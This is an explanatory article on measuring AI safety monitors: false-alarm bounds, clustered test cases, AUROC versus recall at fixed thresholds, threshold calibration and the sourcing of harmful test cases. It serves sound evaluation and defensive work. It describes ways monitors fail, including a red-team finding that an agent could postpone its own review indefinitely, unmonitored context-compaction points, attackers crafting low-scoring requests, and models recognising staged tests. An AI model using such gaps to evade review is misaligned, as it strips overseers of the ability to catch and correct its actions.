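A test with no errors at all has a simple exact answer. If the true false-positive rate is α, one benign session passes with probability 1 − α, and n independent sessions all pass with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Once that probability is no more than a small number δ, such as 5%, a clean test would be surprising at a rate of α and even more so at any higher rate. The company can then claim a rate below α with confidence 1 − δ. Taking logarithms of (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

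n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

| Claim about the false-positive rate | Clean sessions needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| below 5% | 59 | 90 |
| below 1% | 299 | 459 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| below 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If a monitor raises no false alarms in n benign sessions, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is approximately 3/n. No false alarms in 300 sessions therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1%. This bound is one-sided, so it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval allows only 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper limit to 1.2% for the same result.

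A monitor needs a true rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing such a test. One with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit of 0.1%, would get through 2,995 benign sessions without a false alarm only 22% of the time. If one false alarm does occur, the company needs about 4,740 sessions to make the same claim. A few hundred benign sessions are too few to show that a threshold keeps false alarms below 0.1%, even if none of them raises a false alarm. The same method applies to recall, so catching all of 30 attacks shows that a monitor's recall is above about 90%.

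A rate measured on a small sample is also uncertain when the monitor gets every benign case wrong. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested whether a language model can tell from another model's reasoning that an irrelevant detail in the prompt changed its answer. In one version of the programming tasks, the user told the model to switch to a different code library because of such a detail, and to leave the detail out of its reasoning. The model switched about 99% of the time, which left only 15 cases in which its choice had not changed. The monitor flagged all 15. Its true negative rate (100% minus the false-positive rate) was therefore 0 of 15, with a 95% Wilson interval from 0 to 20.4%. The upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval would be 21.8%.

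The researchers' summary score multiplies the detection rate by the square root of the product of two true negative rates, this one and another measured on prompts without the detail. If either true negative rate is zero, the score is zero. The researchers withheld the score because it would have depended on a handful of cases. With the other two rates at their measured values, the upper end of this true negative rate's interval would give a score of 0.42.

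The researchers also calculated a score of 0.82 by borrowing a true negative rate of 77.8% from the version in which the user mentioned the detail only in passing. That score deserves little weight, because fifteen cases are enough to rule out 77.8%, though too few to estimate the true negative rate precisely. According to the researchers, a low rate is to be expected here because a model that ignores the instruction often still discusses it in its reasoning, and they had told the monitor to count deference to an instruction as influence.

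### A rise of 19 refusals

Small differences between two rates need even more data to measure. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. They found that the model refused 0.38 percentage points more of them with the classifiers than without, a net difference of 19 conversations. Where they report the increase, they call it small and draw a normal-approximation interval around each system's refusal rate, but they give no test of the difference. Anthropic later compared its two-stage system with this 0.38-point increase.

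Separate intervals around the two rates cannot show whether the rise is real, because the systems were judged on the same sample and 19 is only the net change. If the classifiers added 19 refusals and removed none, the standard error of the difference is about √19, or 4.4 conversations, and the rise is clearly real, somewhere between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. But a model's own refusals can vary from run to run. If 119 conversations were refused only with the classifiers and 100 only without them, the net difference is still 19, with a standard error of about √219, or 14.8, and an interval from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 1.0.

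In the second case, a significance test would use this same split and find no significant increase. That would mean only that the test could not rule out zero. It could not rule out an increase of a full percentage point either, which for the company would mean about 1,000 more refusals a week. To show that a new monitor does not noticeably annoy users, a developer should choose the largest rise it would tolerate, say 0.5 points, and check that the whole interval lies below it. With a small sample, this is hard to show, even though it is easy to find no significant increase.

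### Variants of one attack

Every calculation so far assumes that the cases are independent. Test sets for monitors often violate this assumption, because it is much easier to vary an existing attack than to invent a new one. If a tester writes twenty rewordings of one attack and the monitor can detect the idea they share, it will probably flag all twenty. The twenty results then carry little more information than one. Statisticians call such a group of related cases a cluster.

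The loss depends on the cluster size m and on the correlation ρ between two results from the same cluster. At ρ = 0, cases within a cluster are no more alike than cases from different ones, and at ρ = 1 they always agree. The variance of an average contains the variance of each result plus the covariance of each pair. Every result has m − 1 partners in its own cluster, each adding ρ times the variance of a single result, so the total grows by a factor known as the design effect:

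design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of cases = n / design effect

Suppose the company tests its monitor on 500 transcripts of harmful agent runs, ten from each of 50 tasks, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 500 transcripts give about as much information as 135 independent ones. At a measured recall of 80%, the margin of error is 6.7 points, compared with 3.5 if the transcripts were independent. To reduce it much further, the company needs more tasks, because even an unlimited number of transcripts from these 50 would be equivalent to at most 50 / 0.3, or 167, independent ones.

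A ρ of 0.3 is realistic for some benchmarks. Miller compared naive standard errors with clustered ones, which account for correlation between results in the same cluster. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage.

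Clustering also affects the headline result for the Constitutional Classifiers. The guarded system blocked 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be 0.6 points. But they all pursued the same ten questions about chemical weapons, about 570 attempts per question. If ρ were only 0.1, the 5,681 attempts would be equivalent to about 98 independent ones, and the margin would be more than 4 points. Nobody has published ρ for these attempts, but questions do differ in difficulty. When Sharma and colleagues set human attackers ten other questions, attackers succeeded on the hardest question in 4 of the submitted reports and on the easiest in more than 30. Attempts that share an attack technique also form clusters, which the design effect for questions doesn't account for.

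When clusters differ in size, or the measure is something like F1, a cluster bootstrap is more convenient than a formula. The analyst draws whole clusters at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, then calculates the rate on this new set. After repeating this a few thousand times, the analyst takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling single cases instead would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow.

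Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, used this method on a benchmark of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, all derived from 200 original harmful requests. They measured how often models comply, but the arithmetic is the same for a monitor. In each of 2,000 rounds, they drew original requests and kept every translation and variant of a request together. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct complied with 13.7% of the translated requests, with an interval from 12.2% to 15.2%. About 2,000 independent prompts would have given an interval of that width.

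In the same results, Olmo complied with none of the original English requests, and its bootstrap interval is 0.0% to 0.0% because resampling zeros can only produce zeros. That interval is too narrow, since with at most 200 requests the zero-event bound still allows a compliance rate of about 1.5%. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that bootstrap intervals perform poorly on small test sets. The bootstrap is also unreliable with few clusters, however many cases each holds, so it would be of little use for a test built on ten questions.

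*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained to resist attacks spread over several messages. It reports a Wilson interval for each of five test collections and a bootstrap interval, clustered by the harmful behaviour requested, for their average. Only the interval for the average allows for correlation between conversations that request the same behaviour. One of the collections has 516 conversations, which apply five attack methods to roughly a hundred behaviours, but its Wilson interval treats all 516 as independent. If ρ is 0.3, that interval should be about one and a half times as wide.

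### Randomness in the model, the monitor and the training

Running the test again on the same cases can also change the result. An agent given the same task twice produces two different transcripts, and a prompted language model may flag a session on one reading and pass it on the next. Miller separates this randomness from the choice of cases. Let x be the probability that the monitor flags a particular session, and σ² the variance of its verdict on that session from one run to the next. The variance of the measured rate is then

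(variance of x across sessions + average σ²) / n

Averaging K runs on each session divides the second term by K and leaves the first unchanged. In Miller's worked example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. With 100 sessions and one run each, the standard error is 5 points. Four runs per session reduce it to 3.5, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 2.9. Repeated runs on one session form a cluster, so an analyst who counted the 400 verdicts as independent would wrongly report 2.5 points, which is lower than any number of repeats could achieve.

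If a prompted monitor answers yes or no without reasoning first, the developer can remove the second term by using the probability the model assigns to "yes" instead of a sampled answer. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, for the same purpose. At zero temperature, a monitor that would otherwise flag a session 60% of the time always flags it. In the worked example, the verdicts no longer vary between runs, but the variance across sessions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The rate can also change. If x is spread evenly between one third and 1, the average rises from 67% to 75%. A developer should therefore test the monitor at the temperature at which it will run.

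None of these intervals account for the choice of monitor or judge (the model that decides whether a response was harmful). Duzan and Cooper Stickland scored the same reasoning with five monitors that differed in model or instructions. When the irrelevant detail appeared as a passing remark in everyday choices such as booking a flight, the detection rate ranged from 4% to 23% across monitors. Ma and colleagues had six judges rate the same model's responses to human-written attacks. An untrained Qwen3-8B gave a safe response in 22.3% of the conversations according to one judge and 53.1% according to another. The sampling error on those 537 conversations is about 3.5 points. Testing more conversations would narrow the interval around each figure but would not bring the two figures closer together.

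Training adds further variation because a trained monitor depends on a random seed, the number that fixes its starting values and the order of its training data. Neuwinger and colleagues used a single seed for their fine-tuned models, so their intervals describe those particular models and do not show how much a second training run would differ. A company about to deploy one finished monitor needs only that monitor's error rates, but researchers who claim that one training method is better than another need to run each method several times and report the spread between runs, since two runs of the same method may differ by as much as the methods do.

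## From a score to an alarm: the threshold and the unit of counting

A monitor has a recall and a false-positive rate only once it has a threshold. Many evaluations instead report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. This area equals the probability that a random harmful session scores higher than a random benign one, counting ties as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

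AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks sessions, but a company that runs the monitor has to decide which sessions to flag. A monitor can rank sessions well overall and still lead to poor decisions at the few thresholds that are practical for the company.

### Equal AUROC, unequal recall

Suppose the company with 100,000 weekly sessions is choosing between two monitors. Monitor A scores 80% of harmful sessions above every benign one, but its scores for the other 20% are distributed like those of benign sessions. Its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Monitor B's scores for harmful sessions are spread evenly across the top fifth of benign scores. A harmful session then outranks the lower 80% of benign sessions and, on average, half of the rest, so the AUROC is again 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.90.

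| False-positive rate | Recall of monitor A | Recall of monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80.0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, both monitors raise 999 false alarms a week. Monitor A catches 80 of the 100 harmful sessions and monitor B catches five. Monitor B is better only at false-positive rates above about 17%, which would give the company about 17,000 false alarms a week. AUROC averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, so the range up to 1% gets only a hundredth of the weight.

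Published monitors show milder versions of the same effect. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, compared a text classifier with a monitor that also used a model's activations at recognising high-stakes requests. The AUROC was only slightly higher for the combination (0.957) than for the text classifier (0.940), but at thresholds set for a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the combination's recall was 64%, compared with 38% for the text classifier.

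### The case for AUROC and the alternatives

AUROC is most useful when nobody yet knows how a monitor will be used. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, point out that without a particular deployment in mind, there is no reason to value correcting one ranking error above another. AUROC weights all such errors equally, since swapping a harmful session with the benign one ranked just above it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. AUROC also does not depend on prevalence, and it uses every benign test session. With 1,000 benign test sessions, recall at a 1% false-positive rate depends on where the ten highest benign scores fall, so it varies more from one test set to the next.

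AUROC's indifference to position is also the main objection to it. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) notes that security researchers compare attacks by their recall at a low false-positive rate, because AUROC hides this figure. The paper also raises a problem of timing. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to warn of sepsis, had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions but 0.62 on those it made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. On predictions made before clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. A monitor that scores an agent's output token by token can also reach a high AUROC by firing once the failure is already visible.

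Partial AUROC averages recall over only the false-positive rates that matter. Over rates from 0% to 1%, average recall is 80.1% for monitor A and 2.5% for monitor B. Gao used partial AUROC as a training objective for a monitor that predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. Optimising for false-positive rates up to 10% lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it raised recall from 77.8% to 81.1% and cut the measured false-positive rate from 8.7% to 6.7%. Choosing by AUROC would therefore have kept the monitor that was worse at that budget. The experiment shows that the two measures can rank monitors differently, but it doesn't show how to train one, because Gao had already inspected the test results and a variant aimed at 5% cut recall at the 5% budget from 71.9% to 57.4%.

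AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall. At the company's prevalence of 0.1%, monitor A has an AUPRC of about 0.80 and monitor B has an AUPRC of 0.005. On a test set that is half harmful, the figures would be 0.94 and 0.83. AUPRC therefore shows monitor B's weakness clearly only if the test set has a realistic share of harmful sessions.

Whether AUPRC is the better measure when harm is rare is a matter of dispute. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that the usual curve deceives the eye on unbalanced data, because readers misjudge what a low false-positive rate means when benign cases are so numerous. McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim that rarity favours AUPRC. They write the two measures as

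AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / flag rate(t)]

Both averages are over the scores t of the harmful sessions, π is the prevalence, and the flag rate is the share of all sessions that score above t. Dividing by the flag rate gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, where the flag rate is low. That suits a company with few reviewers. If a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, the errors that matter most are harmful sessions with low scores, and AUPRC gives those the least weight. The choice of metric therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does, whatever the prevalence.

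McDermott and colleagues also found that AUPRC favours groups in which positive cases are more common. In a simulation where 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive, selecting models by AUPRC improved the ranking mostly within the first group. A developer who selects monitors by AUPRC may therefore choose one that detects common misuse well but rare sabotage poorly. Saito and Rehmsmeier's point about how people read the ROC plot still holds, though a logarithmic axis for the false-positive rate partly addresses it by expanding the range below 1%.

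### What one error is an error about

So far each session has had one score. Many monitors score every step, message or token of a session and raise an alarm if any score passes the threshold. An evaluation then has to state its unit of counting, which is what one error is an error about. Suppose a benign session offers n chances to alarm, each with a false-positive rate of p. If the chances are independent, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

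session false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chances to alarm in a session | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session rate at 1% per chance | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| Session rate at 5% per chance | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

If the company's sessions have ten steps and its 1% false alarm rate is per step rather than per session, it will get about 9,550 false alarms a week instead of 999.

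Steps within a session are rarely independent. If the monitor alarms either at every step of a session or at none, the session rate equals the per-step rate p. If no session ever has two alarms, it is n × p for sessions of n steps. A rate of 5% per step can therefore mean a session rate anywhere from 5% to 50% over ten steps. Testing more steps does not narrow that range, so the company has to count sessions with alarms. If it has only a per-step rate, it can divide its session budget by the number of steps, since 0.1% per step keeps ten-step sessions at or below 1% whatever the dependence. When alarms cluster heavily, this is stricter than necessary and lowers recall.

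*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured both rates on the same agents. A target agent running on Qwen3-32B holds a secret, such as a software credential, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the target sometimes reveals it. An activation probe scores each of the target's model calls before the call produces any output. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, where the second agent never asks for the secret.

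On new episodes, the probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret (82%) and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the target refused to the end. Its AUROC was 0.98 for comparisons between calls from the same scenario and round. Refusing episodes had a median of 23 scored calls, so if each call had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, about 69% of these episodes would get at least one flag. The actual figure was 30 of 51 (59%), because the 77 flagged calls often fell in the same episodes. The 5.5% rate describes the workload if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but if a flag halts the agent, the monitor stops 59% of the agents that kept the secret.

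Raghav then raised the threshold until only 2 of the 51 refusing episodes had a flag. At that threshold, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes, or 26%. Adding a second check on the same input did not help. When halting required the probe to agree with a text classifier or language-model monitor, the best pairing caught nine. The 26% has an interval from 3% to 58% and is probably too high, since Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off. A threshold set on the probe's training episodes flagged 29% of the refusing test episodes instead of about 5%. All six scenarios come from one template, so other agents may show a larger or smaller gap between the two rates.

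*ConfGuard* (2026) reports a similar gap for a monitor of agents that schedule machine maintenance. The target rate of needless interventions was 5%, but a threshold calibrated on separate windows of data gave an average rate of 9.8% on machines that ran until they failed. Every version of the monitor stayed below 5% after calibration on the machines' whole histories.

### Fixing the threshold with a guarantee

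A threshold that flags exactly 1% of the calibration sessions may well flag more than 1% of new ones. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives a way to limit that risk for any monitor that produces a score. It uses order statistics, which are the calibration scores sorted by size. A company that wants a false-positive rate of at most α with 95% confidence can use the following procedure.

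1. Fix the monitor, so that nothing about it changes afterwards.
2. Collect m independent benign sessions that played no part in training, and give each session its highest score over all its chances to alarm.
3. Sort these scores from highest to lowest. The candidate thresholds are the highest score, the second highest and so on, and the monitor will flag only sessions that score strictly above the threshold.
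4. For the rth highest score, calculate the probability that the true false-positive rate there is above α.
5. Choose the largest r for which this probability is at most 5%.

For the fourth step, imagine the score that exactly a share α of all benign sessions exceed. Nobody knows it, but the rth highest calibration score falls below it only if fewer than r of the m calibration sessions score above it. Each session does so with probability α, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and

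probability of exceeding α = Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j sessions from m. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, restate the same sum with the scores in ascending order.

With 1,000 benign sessions and a budget of 1%, the sum is 2.9% for the fifth highest score and 6.6% for the sixth. The company therefore sets the threshold at the fifth highest score and flags only four calibration sessions. The true rate will then average 0.5%, so being confident of staying within the budget means leaving half of it unused. With 10,000 sessions, the company could flag about 83 of them and use most of the budget.

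The highest benign score can serve as the threshold only if there are enough benign sessions. As in a test with no false alarms, the minimum is 59 sessions for a 5% budget and 29 for a 10% budget. With fewer, no finite threshold provides the guarantee. Ties also affect which scores the monitor can flag. If a prompted language model gives scores from 0 to 10 and 40 of the 1,000 benign sessions share the highest score of 8, the threshold is 8 and the monitor flags only 9 and 10. Flagging 8 as well would have put the measured false-positive rate at 4%.

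Conformal risk control is a less strict method. Suppose a threshold flags k of n benign calibration sessions. If a new benign session is of the same kind, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when ranked with them by score. It triggers an alarm only if it takes one of the first k + 1 places, so the probability of a false alarm, averaged over calibration sets, is at most (k + 1) / (n + 1). The company lowers the threshold as far as it can while keeping this bound within its false-alarm budget. With 1,000 calibration sessions and a 1% budget, the threshold can flag nine of them.

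| How the threshold is set (1% budget, 1,000 benign sessions) | Calibration sessions flagged | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate is above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh highest score, for a measured rate of 1% | 10 | 1.1% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 1.0% | 46% |
| Order statistics at 95% confidence | 4 | 0.5% | 3% |

Conformal risk control keeps to its limit on average, but almost half the companies that used it this way would get a threshold whose true rate is above 1%. *PrefixGuard* set its 10% limit on false alarms with a method from the same family, and that limit also held only on average.

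In its general form, the method also covers losses other than false alarms, provided that the loss never rises as the threshold moves in the cautious direction. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this condition the loss can exceed the limit by any amount. False alarms meet the condition because raising the threshold can only remove flags, but precision does not, because raising the threshold can remove correct flags faster than wrong ones. *ReCIRC* (2026) shows that the average loss also cannot fall far below the limit. For false alarms with 1,000 calibration sessions, the gap is at most about 0.2 percentage points.

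*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of guarantee to monitors that watch an output as a model writes it. Another model rates the safety of the output after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the rating falls below a threshold. Each sequence counts as at most one false alarm, however many steps it has. The paper calibrates the threshold in two ways, by conformal risk control and by a stricter bound that holds for all but a chosen share of calibration sets.

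On mathematical problems, where a wrong solution counted as an unsafe output, both versions of the simple threshold kept false alarms within the set limits for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solves 90% of the problems, and for a Mistral model that solves 26%. A more complex competing method trains a separate estimator for each step and runs a sequential hypothesis test. On the Mistral model, one of its two versions exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%. The competing method detected more wrong solutions, but the simple thresholds raised the alarm earlier, about halfway through the solution.

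False alarms also stayed within the limits on two collections of harmful exchanges, but recall was close to 100% on one and below 80% on the other. The rating model had been specially trained for the first collection, while the researchers used the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard for the second. For mathematics, replacing the rating model with the Mistral model's own confidence in its words, which requires no extra computation, reduced recall from over 90% to about 50% at a limit of 30%. Calibration controls the false alarms of a poor score but doesn't help it detect harm. Schirmer and colleagues' method can also limit missed detections by calibrating on unsafe sequences, but then the false-alarm rate has no limit. They tested limits of 5% and above, so their results provide little evidence about limits of 1% or 0.1%.

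### Gao's audit of four monitoring tasks

Gao used the order-statistic method at 95% confidence to check whether monitors with good AUROCs also make usable alarms. The audit covers four tasks.

- Models Under Pressure: recognise requests where much is at stake. One request is one unit.
- LASR: predict, before the model writes anything, whether it will refuse a request. The unit is again one request.
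- AgentDojo: predict whether an agent will carry out an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output. The unit is a security case, which the agent attempts ten times.
- ST-WebAgentBench: predict whether a browser agent will fail a task in customer-management software. The unit is a task template.

In each task, Gao compared a monitor that uses the visible text, one that uses activations, and a joint monitor that uses both. The table gives the rates on test data at thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5% and 10%.

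| Task and monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Recall, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Recall, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, activations at the last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
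| AgentDojo, mean activations | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

On the first two tasks the alarms work, though less well than one would expect from the AUROCs. Gao required 80% recall at both budgets, a figure Gao describes as the project's own rule, and neither joint monitor met this requirement. The LASR test set shares 207 of its 969 requests with the official training set, but recall at the 5% budget was still 70.7% on the other 762.

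At the 5% budget, the AgentDojo monitor that averages activations over the whole request caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, despite an AUROC of 0.92. Part of this gap arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the recall counts cases. The other two AgentDojo monitors in the table allow a fairer comparison because their AUROCs also refer to cases. They caught one and two of the 38.

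On AgentDojo, by contrast, both monitors exceeded the 10% budget. The activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases and the joint monitor in 15. Gao had set the threshold at the fifth highest of 100 calibration scores. If the calibration and test cases were alike, that threshold would typically produce about four false alarms, and the probability of 14 or more would be 0.0017. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the test cases probably differed from the calibration cases, even though both came from the same benchmark and neither the code nor the threshold had changed.

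ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 benign task templates for calibration, too few for either budget under the strict guarantee. Gao left the alarm switched off and did not report the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success. With 23 templates, conformal risk control would have allowed a threshold even at 5%, because 1/24 is 4.2%, but that limit would have held only on average.

Gao notes that the ten attempts per AgentDojo case represent a system that may retry a task, so the results do not apply to an agent that runs once or stops at the first alarm. A case can also count as both safe and unsafe, as 31 did, if the agent behaves safely in some attempts and unsafely in others. When Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case, the false alarm rates were close to the 10% budget, at 8.8% for the text monitor and 11.8% for the joint one, though these rates are based on 34 cases.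 The text monitor's recall ranged from 5% to 94% depending on which of the ten attempts was used.

The evidence has other limits. The 38 unsafe cases fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand. The two agent tasks involve one layer of one small model, and AgentDojo covers only one type of attack. Gao's audit did not measure the burden of reviews or wrongly blocked actions. Activation monitors improved recall considerably on the first two tasks, and Gao does not conclude that they fail in general. The audit supports the narrower conclusion that an AUROC above 0.9 does not establish that a usable threshold exists.

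### When deployment differs from calibration

Both methods assume that new benign sessions resemble the calibration sessions. Conformal risk control requires the calibration and new sessions to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The order-statistic guarantee requires them to be independent draws from one distribution.

Ordinary changes in use break the assumption. Suppose the company has calibrated its monitor to a 1% false-positive rate on ten-step sessions, and a new product doubles their length. If the steps are independent, the rate rises to 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, and weekly false alarms rise from 999 to about 1,990. New customers can also raise the rate if their work looks more suspicious, as security testing does. An attacker who learns to write requests that score low reduces the monitor's recall while its false-positive rate stays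 within the budget.

A limit that holds on average can also fail for one part of the traffic. At the 5% budget on AgentDojo, the text monitor raised false alarms in 2 of 75 cases, or 2.7%. Both were in Slack tasks, where the rate was 14.3%. A company that wants the limit to hold for each customer group has to calibrate on each group separately, with enough benign sessions from each.

The company can notice an overrun of its false-positive budget sooner than a loss of recall. Nearly all of its flags are false alarms, so a weekly count of 2,000 instead of the expected 1,079 points to a change in the benign traffic or a wave of attacks. Reading a sample of the flags will show which. To recalibrate, the company can draw a random sample of recent sessions and sort them by score. Only the top of the list affects the threshold, so reviewers can read down from the highest score, set aside any harmful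 sessions, and stop at the fifth benign one.

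## Where the recall figure comes from: test cases, labels and missed harm

Measuring recall requires harmful sessions, whereas resetting a threshold requires only benign ones, which every company has in abundance. The company in the running example has about 100 harmful sessions a week among 100,000, and it doesn't know which they are. Developers therefore write harmful cases themselves, hire people or train models to produce them, or collect them from past incidents. The recall they report is measured on these cases, so it applies to live traffic only if the harmful sessions there are similar.

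### Where harmful cases come from

Synthetic transcripts are the easiest to obtain. A person or a language model writes a session in which something harmful happens, so the label is known from the start. These transcripts can cover disasters that have never occurred. However, both the writing and the checking tend to favour clear cases.

*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, describes *SingStreamBench*, a collection for testing monitors that assess a response while a model is writing it. The team took labelled exchanges from existing safety collections and kept only those whose labels three language models unanimously confirmed. This removes wrong labels, but it also removes harmful exchanges that are hard for language models to recognise, which can inflate recall. Suppose 70 of 100 harmful cases are clear and 30 are ambiguous, and a monitor flags 95% of the clear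 ones and 45% of the ambiguous ones. Its recall is 80%. If the checking removes every ambiguous case, the same monitor's measured recall rises to 95%. The bias is probably greatest when the monitor is itself a language model, because it will tend to miss the same cases as the models that checked the labels.

The Ant Group team also noticed that in most collections the harmful content begins near the start of the response, so a monitor can do well just by reacting to the user's question. The team therefore put harmless background, or answers to other questions, before some harmful passages, and paired some harmful questions with safe refusals. One existing monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B in its strict setting, had a token-level AUROC of 0.955 on the older FineHarm collection and 0.868 on the new one.

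Red-team testers try to get past the monitor and change their approach when they fail. They find weaknesses that nobody would have thought to include in a test set, but the share of attempts the monitor catches can change abruptly. If a tester fails 99 times and then finds a method that always works, the monitor will have caught 99% of the first 100 attempts but will catch none of the next 100 if the tester keeps using that method.

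Red teams can also find faults unrelated to the monitor's judgement. METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in July and August 2026. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, gives some of their findings. About 10% of the internal Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the system did not check the points where an agent condenses its earlier work to free up room. The monitor also ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone its review indefinitely by continuing to work.

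A test that feeds finished transcripts to the monitor cannot reveal either fault. If 10% of the company's sessions never reached its monitor, and harm was as common in those sessions as in the rest, the recall of 80% would be 72% in practice. Recall would be zero if the agent had learned to postpone the monitor's review. METR and Redwood tested the version of the monitor in use until 21 July, and OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the faults.

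Researchers can also train a model to misbehave, for example to pursue a hidden goal, and then let it work on ordinary tasks. They know what behaviour to look for, and the transcripts are real model output. But auditors find hidden behaviours more easily in models that learned them from synthetic documents than in models that learned them from demonstrations, so a monitor's recall may also depend heavily on the training method. A model that acquired the same behaviour by accident might show it differently.

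Real incidents don't have this artificiality, but they are few, and a developer knows only about those that somebody noticed. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident is the best-known test of this kind. The incident began during internal cybersecurity evaluations. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in those evaluations, so the replay shows what the present monitors would have done if they had been running. OpenAI had also strengthened those monitors in response to the incident, so the incident is closer to training data than to a fresh test.

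Real use also exposes failures that no test covered. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods had revealed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations from what it had seen, and strengthened the model and its safeguards before restoring access. Such cases can be used to check whether a later monitor would catch a repeat, but they give little evidence of whether it would catch an unfamiliar failure.

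The model may also recognise that a test is staged. In its December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test is looking for, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for ranking them. Staged sessions used to test a monitor may contain talk of being tested that would be absent from real misbehaviour.

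OpenAI also asks models to continue de-identified production conversations, while a second language model simulates the agent's tool responses. This makes the tasks realistic, though models can still tell they are being tested if the simulated responses are inconsistent.

### Averages over attack types

Most test sets mix several kinds of harm, and the overall recall depends on the mix. Suppose the company's 100 harmful test sessions fall into three types.

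| Type of harm | Test sessions | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude requests for harmful help | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Disguised requests | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| Sabotage by the agent | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The overall recall is the average of the three types' recalls, weighted by each type's share of the test set. With equal numbers of each type, the same monitor would have an overall recall of 62%. The 80% is right for live traffic only if the three types occur there in the same proportions as in the test set, and the proportions in live traffic can change quickly. Attackers who find that crude requests fail will switch to disguised ones, and the recall against them will then be 70%.

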